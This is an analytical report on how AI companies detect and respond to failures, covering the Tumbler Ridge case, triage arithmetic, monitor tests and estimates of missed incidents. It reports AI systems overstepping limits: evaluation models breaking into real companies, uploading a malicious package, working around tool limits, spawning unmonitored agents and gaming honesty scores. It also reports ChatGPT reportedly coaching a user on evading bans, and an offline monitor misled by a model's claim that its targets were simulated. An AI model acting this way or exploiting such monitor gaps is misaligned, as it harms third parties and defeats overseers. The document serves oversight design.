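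On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the secondary school. OpenAI has said that its automated tools and investigators identified the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for misuse connected with violence, and that it banned the user. After the shooting, the Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the conversations, which described gun violence, and that some had wanted to alert the Canadian police. Managers decided against it. OpenAI said the account had not met its threshold for a referral because it had seen no credible or imminent planning. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the attack.

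OpenAI's systems had flagged the account, and employees understood the English conversations well enough to disagree about what to do, so more night staff or a better filter would have made no difference. The employees lacked local information. Police officers had been to the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns and had once removed guns, which they later returned. Violent fantasies look more alarming in someone with that history, which OpenAI's staff did not know about. The police knew the history but not the conversations, and a referral in June would have given them both. It is impossible to know whether they would then have prevented the shooting.

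The ban didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT either; OpenAI later found a second account. Follman (2026), in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*, describes conversations in which the chatbot offered advice such as "You can still be twisted" and "Just be clever about it". MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) repeats the claim that ChatGPT gave tips on avoiding another ban. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) adds that the chatbot reportedly suggested presenting violent scenarios as fiction, but cautions that the original article, in the magazine Mother Jones, does not describe its sources. Follman was still trying to get answers from OpenAI in late September, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises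 ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*.

If the claims are right, banning the first account may have made the user harder to watch. After a ban, a dangerous person can open a new account, and reviewers then see the new messages without the earlier history.

OpenAI described its changes in a letter to the Canadian government in late February. It had relaxed its criteria so that staff could refer a user to the police even if the user hadn't mentioned a target, a method and a time. It said that under the new criteria it would have referred the account it banned in June. It also set up a direct contact with the Canadian police and promised to get better at detecting banned users who return. The company made more than 200 police referrals worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, but without a comparable earlier figure it is hard to tell how much difference the new criteria made.

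These changes were voluntary. The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general has asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI. In the EU, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act already requires a service that stores users' content to promptly inform the police in the country concerned if it suspects a crime threatening someone's life. If it can't identify the country, it can inform the police in the country where it has its EU base, or Europol. It is unclear whether this rule covers private conversations with a chatbot.

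A lower threshold also means that more people who were writing a thriller or venting about a colleague will get a visit from the police, which could be dangerous in some countries. A government that jails its critics might treat an angry message about a minister as a threat, and a company that referred the message would be helping to find its author. OpenAI's relaxed criteria may suit Canada but be wrong for a country where people have good reason to fear the police.

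### The case for central teams

Despite these differences between countries, there are good reasons to keep the decisions in one place rather than put a team in each country. Credible threats are rare. OpenAI made about 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, so a team in a country that accounted for 1% of them would have made about two. A reviewer who sees so few cases will learn slowly and may panic at the first. A central team sees all of them and can learn which warning signs tended to matter.

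Central teams can also apply one standard. With 50 national teams, a message that leads to a police visit in one country might lead to a warning in another because the two managers have different temperaments. A central team is also more likely to notice that similar complaints from Chile, Poland and Kenya have the same cause. The EU has applied some of this reasoning to regulators. It gave the AI Office sole charge of many systems that the large AI companies build on their own models, which has reduced the risk that a small country's authority has to investigate OpenAI alone.

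The argument for a central team is strong when decisions depend on judgement and weaker when they depend on local facts. In June 2025, OpenAI's central team applied its threshold to the Tumbler Ridge case without knowing what the local police knew. Applying the same rule everywhere doesn't produce equally good decisions if staff know a great deal about California and very little about northern British Columbia.

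A central team can have those facts without an office in every country if it keeps a current file for each one. The file should list helplines and their opening hours, a police contact who answers at night, and which authority to notify, with a warning where a police visit could put the user at risk. If each file took 20 hours a year to maintain, 190 countries would need 3,800 hours, or about two full-time jobs. For the hardest cases, the team would also need someone in the country to call, such as a clinician or a local organisation on a retainer. These contacts will be most difficult to find in countries where few outsiders are watching.

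## What automated triage changes

A central team can apply its knowledge of a country only to the cases it receives. In a large product, software selects most of those cases, decides which ones people should read first and closes the rest unread. Automation can cut the amount people have to read by a factor of fifty, but it also creates new ways to miss a case.

### From a score to a decision

A full triage system starts by scoring every event, whether a whole conversation or a single action by an agent, so this step has to use little compute. Hash-matching uses very little, but it detects only files that investigators have already identified. Anthropic's Transparency Hub attributes 12,614 of the company's child-exploitation reports for January to June 2026 to hash-matching and 2,018 to a classifier for new material. Only 193 reports concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers. These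 may be rarer on the service, or they may be much harder for software to detect than a known image.

The system then passes everything that scores above a threshold to human reviewers. It makes sense to set a lower threshold for suicide than for spam, because a missed suicidal user may die, while a false alarm takes a few minutes to read in either case.

Next, the system groups duplicates. If 400 flagged conversations contain the same wrong dose of the same medicine, a reviewer needs to read only three or four of them and know that there are 400. Grouping can also reveal patterns that look trivial in a single conversation. In October, Anthropic described unintended actions by Claude that included using URL-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. One shortened link would hardly deserve a reviewer's time, but a few hundred would suggest that the model routinely works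 around the limits. Grouping is riskier for emergencies, because a reviewer who closes 50 similar conversations at once may close one from somebody in real danger.

A larger, slower model then reads each remaining case in context and drops those it judges harmless. Companies divide work between models and people in a similar way before release. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes safety tests in which models grade Claude's answers and people check the grading.

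The system ranks the remaining conversations. It should weigh severity as well as probability, since a conversation that is 90% likely to be a minor scam should wait behind one that is 10% likely to come from someone about to take an overdose. It also needs to move cases up as they age, or reviewers may never read the ones at the bottom.

After triage, each case goes to a person who can judge it. Microsoft warns that many companies' incident categories come from ordinary computer security and don't cover harms such as dangerous instructions, so staff file those cases under "other", where nobody is likely to spot a pattern.

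In some cases the system acts without waiting for human review. It can show a helpline number, refuse to answer, block an agent's action or suspend an account. Whether it should act alone depends heavily on what share of the flagged cases are real.

### A hundred million conversations a day

Suppose a product has 100 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are serious. Its filter has 95% recall and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, which would be very good by the standards of the published tests. The filter catches 950 serious conversations and misses 50. It also flags 0.1% of the 99,999,000 harmless ones, or about 100,000, so under 1% of the flagged conversations are serious. Reading all the flagged conversations at five minutes each would take about 1,050 eight-hour shifts a day.

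Now add a second model that keeps 90% of the real cases it reads and drops 99% of the false alarms.

| | Filter alone | Filter and second model |
|---|---|---|
| Serious cases that reach people | 950 | 855 |
| False alarms that reach people | About 100,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of cases that are real | 0.9% | 46% |
| Eight-hour shifts of reading a day | About 1,050 | 19 |
| Serious cases missed | 50 | 145 |

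The second model nearly triples the number of missed cases. Finding the extra 95 by having people read everything would take about 1,030 more shifts a day, or 11 shifts for each case. No company is likely to pay for that, and the money would probably prevent more harm elsewhere.

The company also has intermediate options that need less staff time. If it could make the second model more lenient, so that it kept 95% of the real cases and dropped 97% of the false alarms, people would read about 3,900 cases a day. This would take 41 shifts instead of 19 and recover about 48 serious cases, at less than half an extra shift each. A company could easily overlook this option if it looked only at the more than a thousand shifts saved by the first design.

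How much reviewers have to read depends mostly on how often the filter flags harmless conversations. If a new slang term or a change in the product doubles the false alarm rate to 0.2%, the second model passes on another 1,000 false alarms a day, which take more than ten extra shifts to read. With only the original 19 shifts, the company's backlog grows by 1,000 cases a day, although there is no more harm than before.

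The example also overstates how well the software would perform. It uses one recall figure for all users, although recall is often lower outside English. The cases that the second model drops will also tend to be the subtle ones, such as a user who hints at suicide without using the word, and people will rarely see these cases and correct the model.

The company can use the same figures to decide which actions software can take alone. If it suspended every account that the filter flagged, it would suspend about 105 harmless users for each serious case. After the second model, there are still 1.2 harmless users for each serious case, which is far too many for a suspension, let alone a call to the police. But showing a helpline number to all 101,000 flagged users would do very little harm and would reach the 95 people whose serious cases the second model later drops. A company can therefore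 let software take mild, reversible actions based on the first score and leave severe ones to a person.

### How Anthropic found its own break-ins

The best-documented example of very large-scale automated triage is Anthropic's search for the four break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity evaluations. None of the break-ins involved customers using Claude. The models ran without the anti-hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

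According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company started looking for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test. Anthropic found the first three in about a day, but they had gone unnoticed for up to three months, with the earliest dating from April.

Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism seems fair. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

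Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The three incidents found in July involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. A random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of those six runs, and a 10% sample a 47% chance. Sampling works well for estimating how often a model is rude, which may happen thousands of times, but finding a handful of break-ins requires searching every run.

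None of the affected organisations raised the alarm, and the two Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions until it told them. In one incident, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. PyPI's automated security systems removed it in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic learned of the upload only through its own review in July.

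Anthropic explains that the first scan missed the fourth incident, from January, because it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts and the agent's search was incomplete. The January transcript never reached the stage where a model would judge it, so a better judge would have made no difference.

The first stage of the wider search that followed narrowed about 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. People spending five minutes on each of those 9.2 million would have needed nearly 96,000 eight-hour shifts. Some transcripts would have taken far longer than five minutes, since the runs behind the incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. The company could not have carried out this search without automated review.

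A wide first stage followed by a careful second one is a sensible way to search old records, but the first stage limits what the search can find. Here the first stage looked for internet access, so a transcript with some other serious problem and no web address would have been among the 98% that Claude did not review.

### Testing monitors on the same records

Anthropic also checked whether monitors it already used elsewhere would have caught three of the incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded the malicious package. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In the third, an internal research model broke into an application belonging to a company unconnected with the exercise.

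| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking classifiers on released models | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
| Auto mode, which checks each action before it runs | 66% of actions blocked | 55% blocked | 7% blocked |
| Offline monitor, which reads records afterwards | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% flagged | Flagged, but only because the model described the harm |

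The hacking classifiers appear to perform best of the three, but they are also the least discriminating. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process), probably because the instructions described an attack. Anthropic doesn't use them or auto mode in cybersecurity evaluations because they would flag too much legitimate testing.

Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, blocks dangerous actions and lets the agent carry on, but asks the user what to do after three blocks in a row. When Anthropic reran parts of the records with the blocks in place, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. The low figure for the internal research model may be due to auto mode's instructions not to block the intended activities of such an exercise.

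Whether a 7% block rate is good enough depends on what happens after a block. If blocks fell at random, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of 50 harmful actions was blocked. That would be plenty if a single block ended the session or alerted a person, but a 7% block rate is nearly useless if the agent can continue with the other 93% of its harmful actions.

Ending a session at the first flag can also interrupt harmless work, and the risk grows with the length of the run. In one of the evaluations, Claude first discovered the outside company's system at its 1,816th action. A monitor that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless actions would have an 84% chance of interrupting a harmless run of that length. A false alarm rate that is tolerable for short conversations can therefore be unworkable for agents that run for hours.

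The offline monitor's failure on Mythos 5 was more worrying, because it classified the attack as permitted based on the model's claim, in its reasoning, that the systems around it were simulated. When Anthropic gave the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, without the reasoning, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. But removing the reasoning would have been a mistake for the internal research model, because its own remarks were the only part of the record that the monitor flagged. It would be safer to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate when the results differ.

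Anthropic has since built monitors to stop agents from escaping their test environments, and it reports that they catch these behaviours reliably. That is encouraging, but the company built them after it knew about the incidents, so it is much less certain how well they would catch a failure that nobody has seen yet.

### Waiting for someone who can act

Software can cut detection to seconds without speeding up the response. OpenAI acknowledges in its own report, cited in Casar's letter, that a team saw the company's models communicating without authorisation as early as late May, but that the significance of this was not escalated. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in about seven weeks later. A better filter would not have helped, because the team had already seen the activity.

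Anthropic found its first three incidents on Friday 24 July and told its testing partner and the affected organisations on Monday 27 July. It may well have needed the time to confirm what had happened, but the organisations spent another weekend unaware of the intrusions. Anthropic was still trying to reach one of them on 30 July.

Anthropic responded much faster to an outside tip in April. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including one of the company's most capable. Anthropic contained the leak within 90 minutes of learning of it. But the access had been open for several weeks, so even an instant response would have shortened the total delay only slightly.

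Microsoft recommends deciding in advance who is in command of an incident. Everyone has to know that this person makes the decisions, even if someone else available has more technical expertise. Microsoft also argues that staff should escalate early, because a late escalation can do far more harm than an unnecessary one. For an AI product, this could mean letting the reviewer on duty switch off a feature for up to 12 hours without asking anyone.

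When software finds problems faster than people can judge them, the reviewers become the bottleneck. This happened at Anthropic in spring 2026 with the practice tasks it uses to train its models. Automated checks flagged tasks that a model could solve by cheating, and a person had to rule on each one. The company was producing tasks faster than it could vet them, and faults began to appear faster than it could filter or fix them. In April it froze all changes for about a month and rebuilt the process. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks during the freeze and put them back only after fixing them.

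A freeze is a good way to clear a backlog if the company controls what arrives. For example, it can stop adding training tasks for a month. It can't stop the public from having crises, so the nearest equivalent for a released product is to hold back new features until the queue is under control, which would at least prevent avoidable growth.

### How much reviewers trust the scores

People who work with automated scores can trust them too little or too much. In the worked example, a reviewer can read 96 cases in a shift. With the filter alone, fewer than one is real on average, and many shifts contain none, so the reviewer will soon expect the next case to be harmless too. Security analysts face similar odds, since only 2% of Arctic Wolf's investigations confirmed a threat. With the second model, about 44 of the 96 cases are real, which makes it much harder to dismiss them by habit. The second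 model may therefore have benefits beyond saving time.

Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags on training tasks as false alarms, and the faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the rules for dismissing a flag. It doesn't say how many flags were wrongly dismissed, so it is hard to say whether the reviewers were careless or overloaded.

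The opposite mistake is to accept a model's account because it is fluent and sounds reasonable. In its July report, Anthropic said Claude had believed its targets were part of a simulation, and treated the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. Its researchers had relied on the same kind of evidence that misled the offline monitor. By September, the company had rerun parts of the records with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. It concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards carrying on, and that the company should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

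The risk is similar when a second model writes a summary for each case. A reviewer who reads "user is drafting a crime novel" at the top of a conversation will probably read the rest as fiction. A company could show the conversation before the summary, or hide the score until the reviewer has made a first judgement. Either change would slow reviews a little. To measure over-trust directly, the company could also add cases with known answers to the queue, some with deliberately misleading scores, and count how often reviewers follow the score.

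### Eleven months without a filter

A fault in an automated system can affect every hour of coverage until someone finds it, whereas a tired reviewer makes mistakes for one night and a colleague on the next shift may notice them. Anthropic disclosed an example of such a fault in its Risk Report of August 2026.

In May 2025, the company first released models with filters that block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. The Next Web, quoting the report, says the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models until April 2026. About 50,000 contractors had access and produced about 133 million exchanges, and most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of these vendors could not have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

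A label meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so the flagged traffic never reached review. A count of flags would have shown zero, falsely suggesting that there was no problem. More reviewers at night would have made no difference, because their queue had no cases from those platforms.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had written on the platforms during those months. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

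That is probably right, but the check was weakest for conversations that looked like red-teaming, which is how a malicious contractor's would have looked. According to the report, a dangerous person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors before April, for instance as a red-teamer. Even if all 30 of the sampled transcripts were innocent, up to about 35 of the 378 could still have been malicious. Reading all of them at 15 minutes each would have taken about 12 shifts, which seems little work for a question about biological weapons.

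Anthropic concluded that the discovery makes it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us". The same Risk Report includes examples of such issues. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's long commentary on the document, quotes Anthropic's admission that filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of the training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models "without anyone noticing". The commentary also describes how an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task. The agent started further unmonitored agents, which staff detected only because other people's computing jobs had disappeared. thezvi suspects that people who claim to have beaten a company's filters have often found a route that the filters don't cover.

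Accuracy tests can't detect this kind of failure. A filter with 95% recall in the lab has a recall of zero on traffic it never receives. A company needs a separate check that the filter is running, which can be as simple as software that sends a recognisable test message through each route into the product every hour and alerts someone if no flag comes back. Over eleven months, an hourly test on the contractor platforms would have revealed the gap about 8,000 times. Somebody would still have had to remember to include those platforms, and Anthropic had not considered them a source of risk in its first Risk Report, published in February while the gap was open.

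### Automatic rollback and human decisions

The fastest response to a bad update is to let software undo it. Suppose a product normally gets 100 serious flags an hour, and the company's software restores the previous version whenever there are 140 or more in an hour. If flags arrive at random, chance alone will trigger a rollback about once every 11,000 hours, or a little less than once a year. A fault that adds 60 flags an hour has about a 95% chance of triggering one in its first hour. If the update went out at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a company that waited for staff to return at 8 a.m. on Monday would not respond for 62 hours.

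The rule is much worse at catching small faults. A fault that adds only ten flags an hour would take nearly two weeks on average to break the hourly limit. A sensible system would also have a daily limit, which is more sensitive because random variation is proportionally smaller in larger totals. If the company also acts when a day's flags reach 2,596, against the usual 2,400, it has about an 80% chance of catching the same fault on its first full day.

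Real traffic is less regular than this because flags rise in the evening, during school holidays and after frightening news. The company should therefore compare each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks, or with users who still have the old version. The second comparison is easiest during a staged release, when both versions are running. Attackers could also send harmful requests in bulk to force a rollback, though counting flagged accounts instead of flags would make this harder.

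A mistaken rollback usually causes a day or two of delay, since the previous version was in use the day before. This makes automatic rollback attractive for routine updates. Automatic rollback is a bad idea when the update repaired something dangerous, because it would bring the danger back. Staff should mark those updates in advance and have software call a person instead.

People remain better at recognising a problem that nobody thought to measure. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one, and adding excessive disclaimers to raise its honesty score. The company discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier point. It could hardly have set a limit for this behaviour in advance. GPT-4o's flattery would also have escaped most automatic rules, because the measures OpenAI was watching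 had improved.

People can hesitate to roll back a system even when the facts are clear. The previous version may lack features that users like or that competitors have, and the staff who have to approve the rollback may have spent months on the new one. With Grok's image tool, a limit agreed before launch would have made the decision harder to put off, because someone would have had to override it openly to keep the feature on.

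Software and people can also share the decision. The classifier that Anthropic now runs during evaluations blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. For a public product, software could immediately restore the version that was working the day before and page the on-call engineer, who would have an hour to reverse the rollback. If the engineer didn't reverse it, or nobody answered at 3 a.m., the product would stay on that version until morning.

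## Estimating what reactive oversight misses

A company choosing between weekend staff, a better reporting form and a better Tamil filter needs some idea of how many more failures each would catch. Nobody can count missed failures directly, but a simple model can estimate their number from a few figures for each language and part of the week.

### A model of missed and delayed cases

The model divides serious failures into cells, such as Tamil conversations at weekends. In a cell with N failures, the filter catches a share f and users report a share r. The company misses N × (1 − f) × (1 − r) failures, assuming users are equally likely to report a failure whether or not the filter caught it. Detected failures wait an average of w hours for someone to read them. Combining the cells gives the total missed and the average delay. If a second model screens the filter's flags and wrongly drops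 some failures before a person sees them, f should be the share that the filter catches and the second model keeps.

A hypothetical product has 1,000 serious failures, 900 in a well-covered language and 100 in a thinly covered one. In the well-covered language, the filter catches 90% of failures and users report 5%. In the thinly covered language, the filter catches 60% and users report 2%. The company therefore misses 900 × 0.10 × 0.95, or about 86 failures, in the well-covered language and 100 × 0.40 × 0.98, or about 39, in the thinly covered one. The thinly covered language accounts for a tenth of the failures but nearly a third of the misses.

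The next table splits these misses by time of week, for a company whose staff read signals from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays.

| Part of the week | Share of failures | Average wait if detected | Missed, well-covered language | Missed, thinly covered language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffed hours | 30% | None | 25 | 12 |
| Weeknights | 33% | 7 hours | 29 | 13 |
| Weekend | 37% | 31 hours | 32 | 14 |
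| Whole week | 100% | 13.8 hours | 86 | 39 |

The waits follow from the rota and the assumption that failures arrive evenly. The other inputs are much less certain. Researchers have measured recall, but only on test sets and mostly for public filters. The chances that someone reports a failure are guesses, loosely based on reporting rates for drug side effects and for Google's coding assistant. The nine-to-one split is also an assumption, because a company knows how its traffic divides between languages but not how its failures do.

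The total missed depends more on the guess about recall in the well-covered language than on the guess about how often users report. If that recall were 80% instead of 90%, the total would rise from 125 to 210. If users reported only a fifth as often in both languages, it would rise from 125 to only 129.

### What each improvement buys

| Change | Missed, well-covered language | Missed, thinly covered language | Failures recovered | Average wait |
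|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 39 | – | 13.8 hours |
| Day shifts on Saturday and Sunday | 86 | 39 | 0 | 4.1 hours |
| Twice as many reports in both languages | 81 | 38 | 5 | 13.8 hours |
| Recall in the thinly covered language raised from 60% to 90% | 86 | 10 | 29 | 13.8 hours |

Weekend staff cut the wait for each of the 875 detected failures by almost ten hours, but they recover none of the missed failures, because those never enter the queue. If the weekend staff can't read the thinly covered language, the 61 failures detected in that language will still wait 13.8 hours on average.

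The value of those ten hours depends on how many failures are emergencies. Suppose one failure in ten is an emergency in which help after 12 hours is useless. The company detects about 88 of these 100 emergencies, but with weekday staff alone it reaches 30 of them too late. Weekend shifts reduce that to seven. The shifts therefore help 23 more people in time, which is close to the 29 failures that the better filter recovers, so a company with many users in crisis has a good case for them even though they detect no additional failures.

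Doubling the reports recovers only five failures if users report at random. If they report only failures that the filter already catches, it recovers none. If they report only failures that the filter misses, it recovers 47, reducing the total missed from 83 to 36. Companies should therefore ask users about problems a filter can't detect, such as whether advice turned out to be wrong.

Better recall in the thinly covered language recovers the most failures in the table, but the comparison somewhat understates the value of better recall in the well-covered language. The well-covered language has nine times as many failures to catch, so one percentage point of recall recovers about nine failures there and only one in the thinly covered language. Raising recall from 90% to 93.5% in the well-covered language would recover as many failures as raising it from 60% to 90% in the thinly covered one.

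Which option is cheaper is an engineering question. Azime and colleagues' gains from a small set of local examples suggest that the first improvements to a weak filter are often easy. Fairness also matters, because the company misses 39% of failures in one language and under 10% in the other. If it looks only at the total, it could leave that difference in place indefinitely.

### Estimating the total from two lists

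The model assumes that the total of 1,000 failures is known, but a real company knows only about the failures somebody found. Capture-recapture estimates the total from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Biologists developed it to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark.

If a company's monitors find 60 incidents, outsiders find 40, and 12 are on both lists, the monitors found 12 of the outsiders' 40, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all incidents, the total is 60 / 0.30 = 200. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two lists' lengths divided by the number of incidents on both, here 60 × 40 / 12. The two lists contain 88 different incidents, so an estimated 112 were found by neither group.

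An overlap of 12 leaves a lot of room for chance. The Chapman estimator, a standard correction for small samples, gives 191 instead of 200, with a 95% range of very roughly 120 to 265. Smaller overlaps make the estimate even less certain. *Validity of a Surveillance System for Childhood Injuries in a Rural Block*, a study in Tamil Nadu, India, had one list of 3 injuries and another of 61, with two injuries on both, and estimated a total of 91. The estimate would have been 183 with one match fewer and 61 with one more.

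### When both lists miss the same cases

The formula assumes that being on one list makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be on the other. The assumption fails if monitors and outsiders overlook the same languages.

Even if the estimate of 200 is exactly right for the well-covered languages, there could be another 100 incidents in Amharic, of which monitors find 5% and outsiders 4%. The lists would then grow to about 65 and 44, but the overlap would hardly change, averaging 12.2. The estimate would become 234, although the true total would be 300. The high overlap in the well-covered languages leads to an overestimate of the share of Amharic incidents that monitors find. If neither source found any Amharic incidents, the estimate would stay at 200 however many there were.

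Separate estimates for each language would avoid this in principle. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* made separate estimates for different groups where its two sources differed by factors such as region or season. But the two Amharic lists contain only about five and four incidents, and there is an 82% chance that they have none in common. If so, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate, which makes the method hard to use in the languages where a company most needs it.

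Tip-offs cause the same kind of error. If a journalist tells the company about an incident and staff add it to the monitors' list, the overlap grows even though the monitors didn't find the incident themselves. Eight such tip-offs in the original example would raise the monitors' list to 68 incidents and the overlap to 20, and the estimate would fall from 200 to 136.

*Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) shows how much this can matter. It used records of problem drug users in England from treatment services, arrests and probation, which refer people to one another. The three sources had recorded 192,551 people. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly but gave totals from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rule for choosing a model would have led to the highest figure, which experts considered infeasible.

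A third list is still useful. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three lists, because two alone can't show whether they depend on each other. But as the English data show, three lists may not be enough without good knowledge of how cases pass between them.

Public AI incident databases are poor candidates for the two lists. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on many of the same news stories, so their overlap is partly due to shared sources. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a collection of aviation accident records, had to abandon a similar estimate because the two outside lists were already merged into its own data. The study by Mumtaz and colleagues can't provide an overlap either, since it counts each of its 480 incidents as found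 either internally or by outsiders, never both.

Some record-keeping errors push the estimate up instead. If a database counts one incident twice and only one copy is matched, the list grows while its overlap with the other list stays the same. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries for 2025 in the OECD's monitor that matched their question about American chatbot users and self-harm. After they removed duplicates and general stories, only three individual cases were left.

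Recording only the first source for each incident also makes the overlap between sources look too small. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) raises this problem and the opposite one, in which media outlets repeat other sources and make the overlap look too large. It estimates that records capture 62% to 81% of deaths on the route. An AI company can avoid both problems by logging every source that found an incident, when each found it, and whether another source had alerted it.

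### How well the method has worked

The most encouraging test comes from Norway, where *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) examined deaths from injuries at work between 2000 and 2003. The labour inspectorate had recorded 171 deaths and the mortality register 141, with 98 in both, which gives an estimate of 246 in total. The researchers then added two compensation registers, and all four together contained exactly 246 deaths.

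The exact match is partly luck. Pairing the inspectorate with one of the compensation registers gave an estimate of 265, and the four registers may have missed a few deaths. Norway was also an easy case for matching, because each resident has an identity number that all the registers use. A newspaper story and a flagged conversation rarely share an identifier that would link them.

Drug safety is closer to the situation of an AI company, because its reports are few and uneven. Rolland, Garnier and colleagues (2021), in *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, found 460 cases in the records of a French university hospital and 67 in the national reporting system, with 59 in both. They estimated a total of 521 cases, including 53 that both sources had missed. Only 12.9% of the estimated total had been reported to the national system, although French law requires health professionals to report side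 effects.

No complete count existed to check this estimate against. The reported cases were more severe than the others, so not all cases were equally likely to be found. If mild cases were also less likely to appear in the hospital's records, the true total would be higher. Outside reports of AI failures are similarly skewed. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, notes that databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

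Software engineers can run a stricter test, because they can put defects into a document and so know the true total. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) used documents with 15 to 29 known defects, each read by six to eight inspectors, and calculated what smaller teams would have estimated. The estimates tended to be too low. No version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and with three, one of the better versions was typically 27% too low. In a later review, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, Petersson, Thelin and colleagues (2004) found many evaluations of the method but called for more experience of using it.

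A company with one set of monitors and one stream of outside reports in effect has two inspectors. The most likely errors make the estimate too low, so 200 is best treated as a rough minimum.

OpenAI has published a result in which its monitor for internal coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. A complete overlap like this can occur even when a monitor misses some cases, although the formula gives an estimate of zero misses. If there were ten such reports, for example, a monitor with only 74% recall would still catch all ten about 5% of the time. Employees also tend to report conspicuous behaviour, which is probably the easiest kind for a monitor to catch.

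### Random audits and their privacy cost

A company can remove the dependence between the lists by making one of them a random sample. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* that the estimate is then valid no matter how unrepresentative the other list is. They applied this to breast cancer recurrences in Atlanta, where staff checked the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients for cases that the usual reports had missed.

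To estimate how many failures it had missed, an AI company would read a random sample of the conversations that nobody had flagged or reported. If it read 1% of them and found two serious failures, it would estimate that it had missed 200 and add those to the failures it already knew about. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) sets out conditions for such a design: the sample must be drawn only after the ordinary reporting period has closed, hardly anyone may refuse to be included, and the check must be accurate. The check would not be accurate if, for example, a reviewer misread conversations in Tamil.

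Serious failures are rare, so even a large sample gives only a rough estimate of how many were missed. If 10 million conversations go unflagged in a month, a 1% sample is 100,000 conversations, which would take about 1,040 eight-hour shifts to review at five minutes per conversation. Finding two failures in that sample would be compatible with anything from about 25 to 720 missed failures that month.

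Reviewers can find missed failures with less reading by sampling more of the conversations that scored just below the filter's threshold. Perhaps 100,000 of the 10 million conversations fall in that band. If reviewers read 2,000 of those and find four failures, the band contains about 200. But if they read another 2,000 from the remaining 9.9 million and find none, that group could still contain nearly 15,000. A filter that works poorly in Amharic may give a dangerous Amharic conversation a very low score, so the failures it misses for this reason will mostly be in the larger group. Audits of this size can find common problems and set an upper limit on rare ones, but they can't show that rare ones are absent.

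Audits also involve reading the private conversations of people who have given no reason for suspicion, and nearly all of those conversations will be harmless. This burden is heavier in less-used languages. Reading 2,000 conversations a month covers one in 500,000 in a language with a billion monthly conversations, but one in 100 in a language with 200,000. In a small community, a reviewer who speaks the language may recognise the person.

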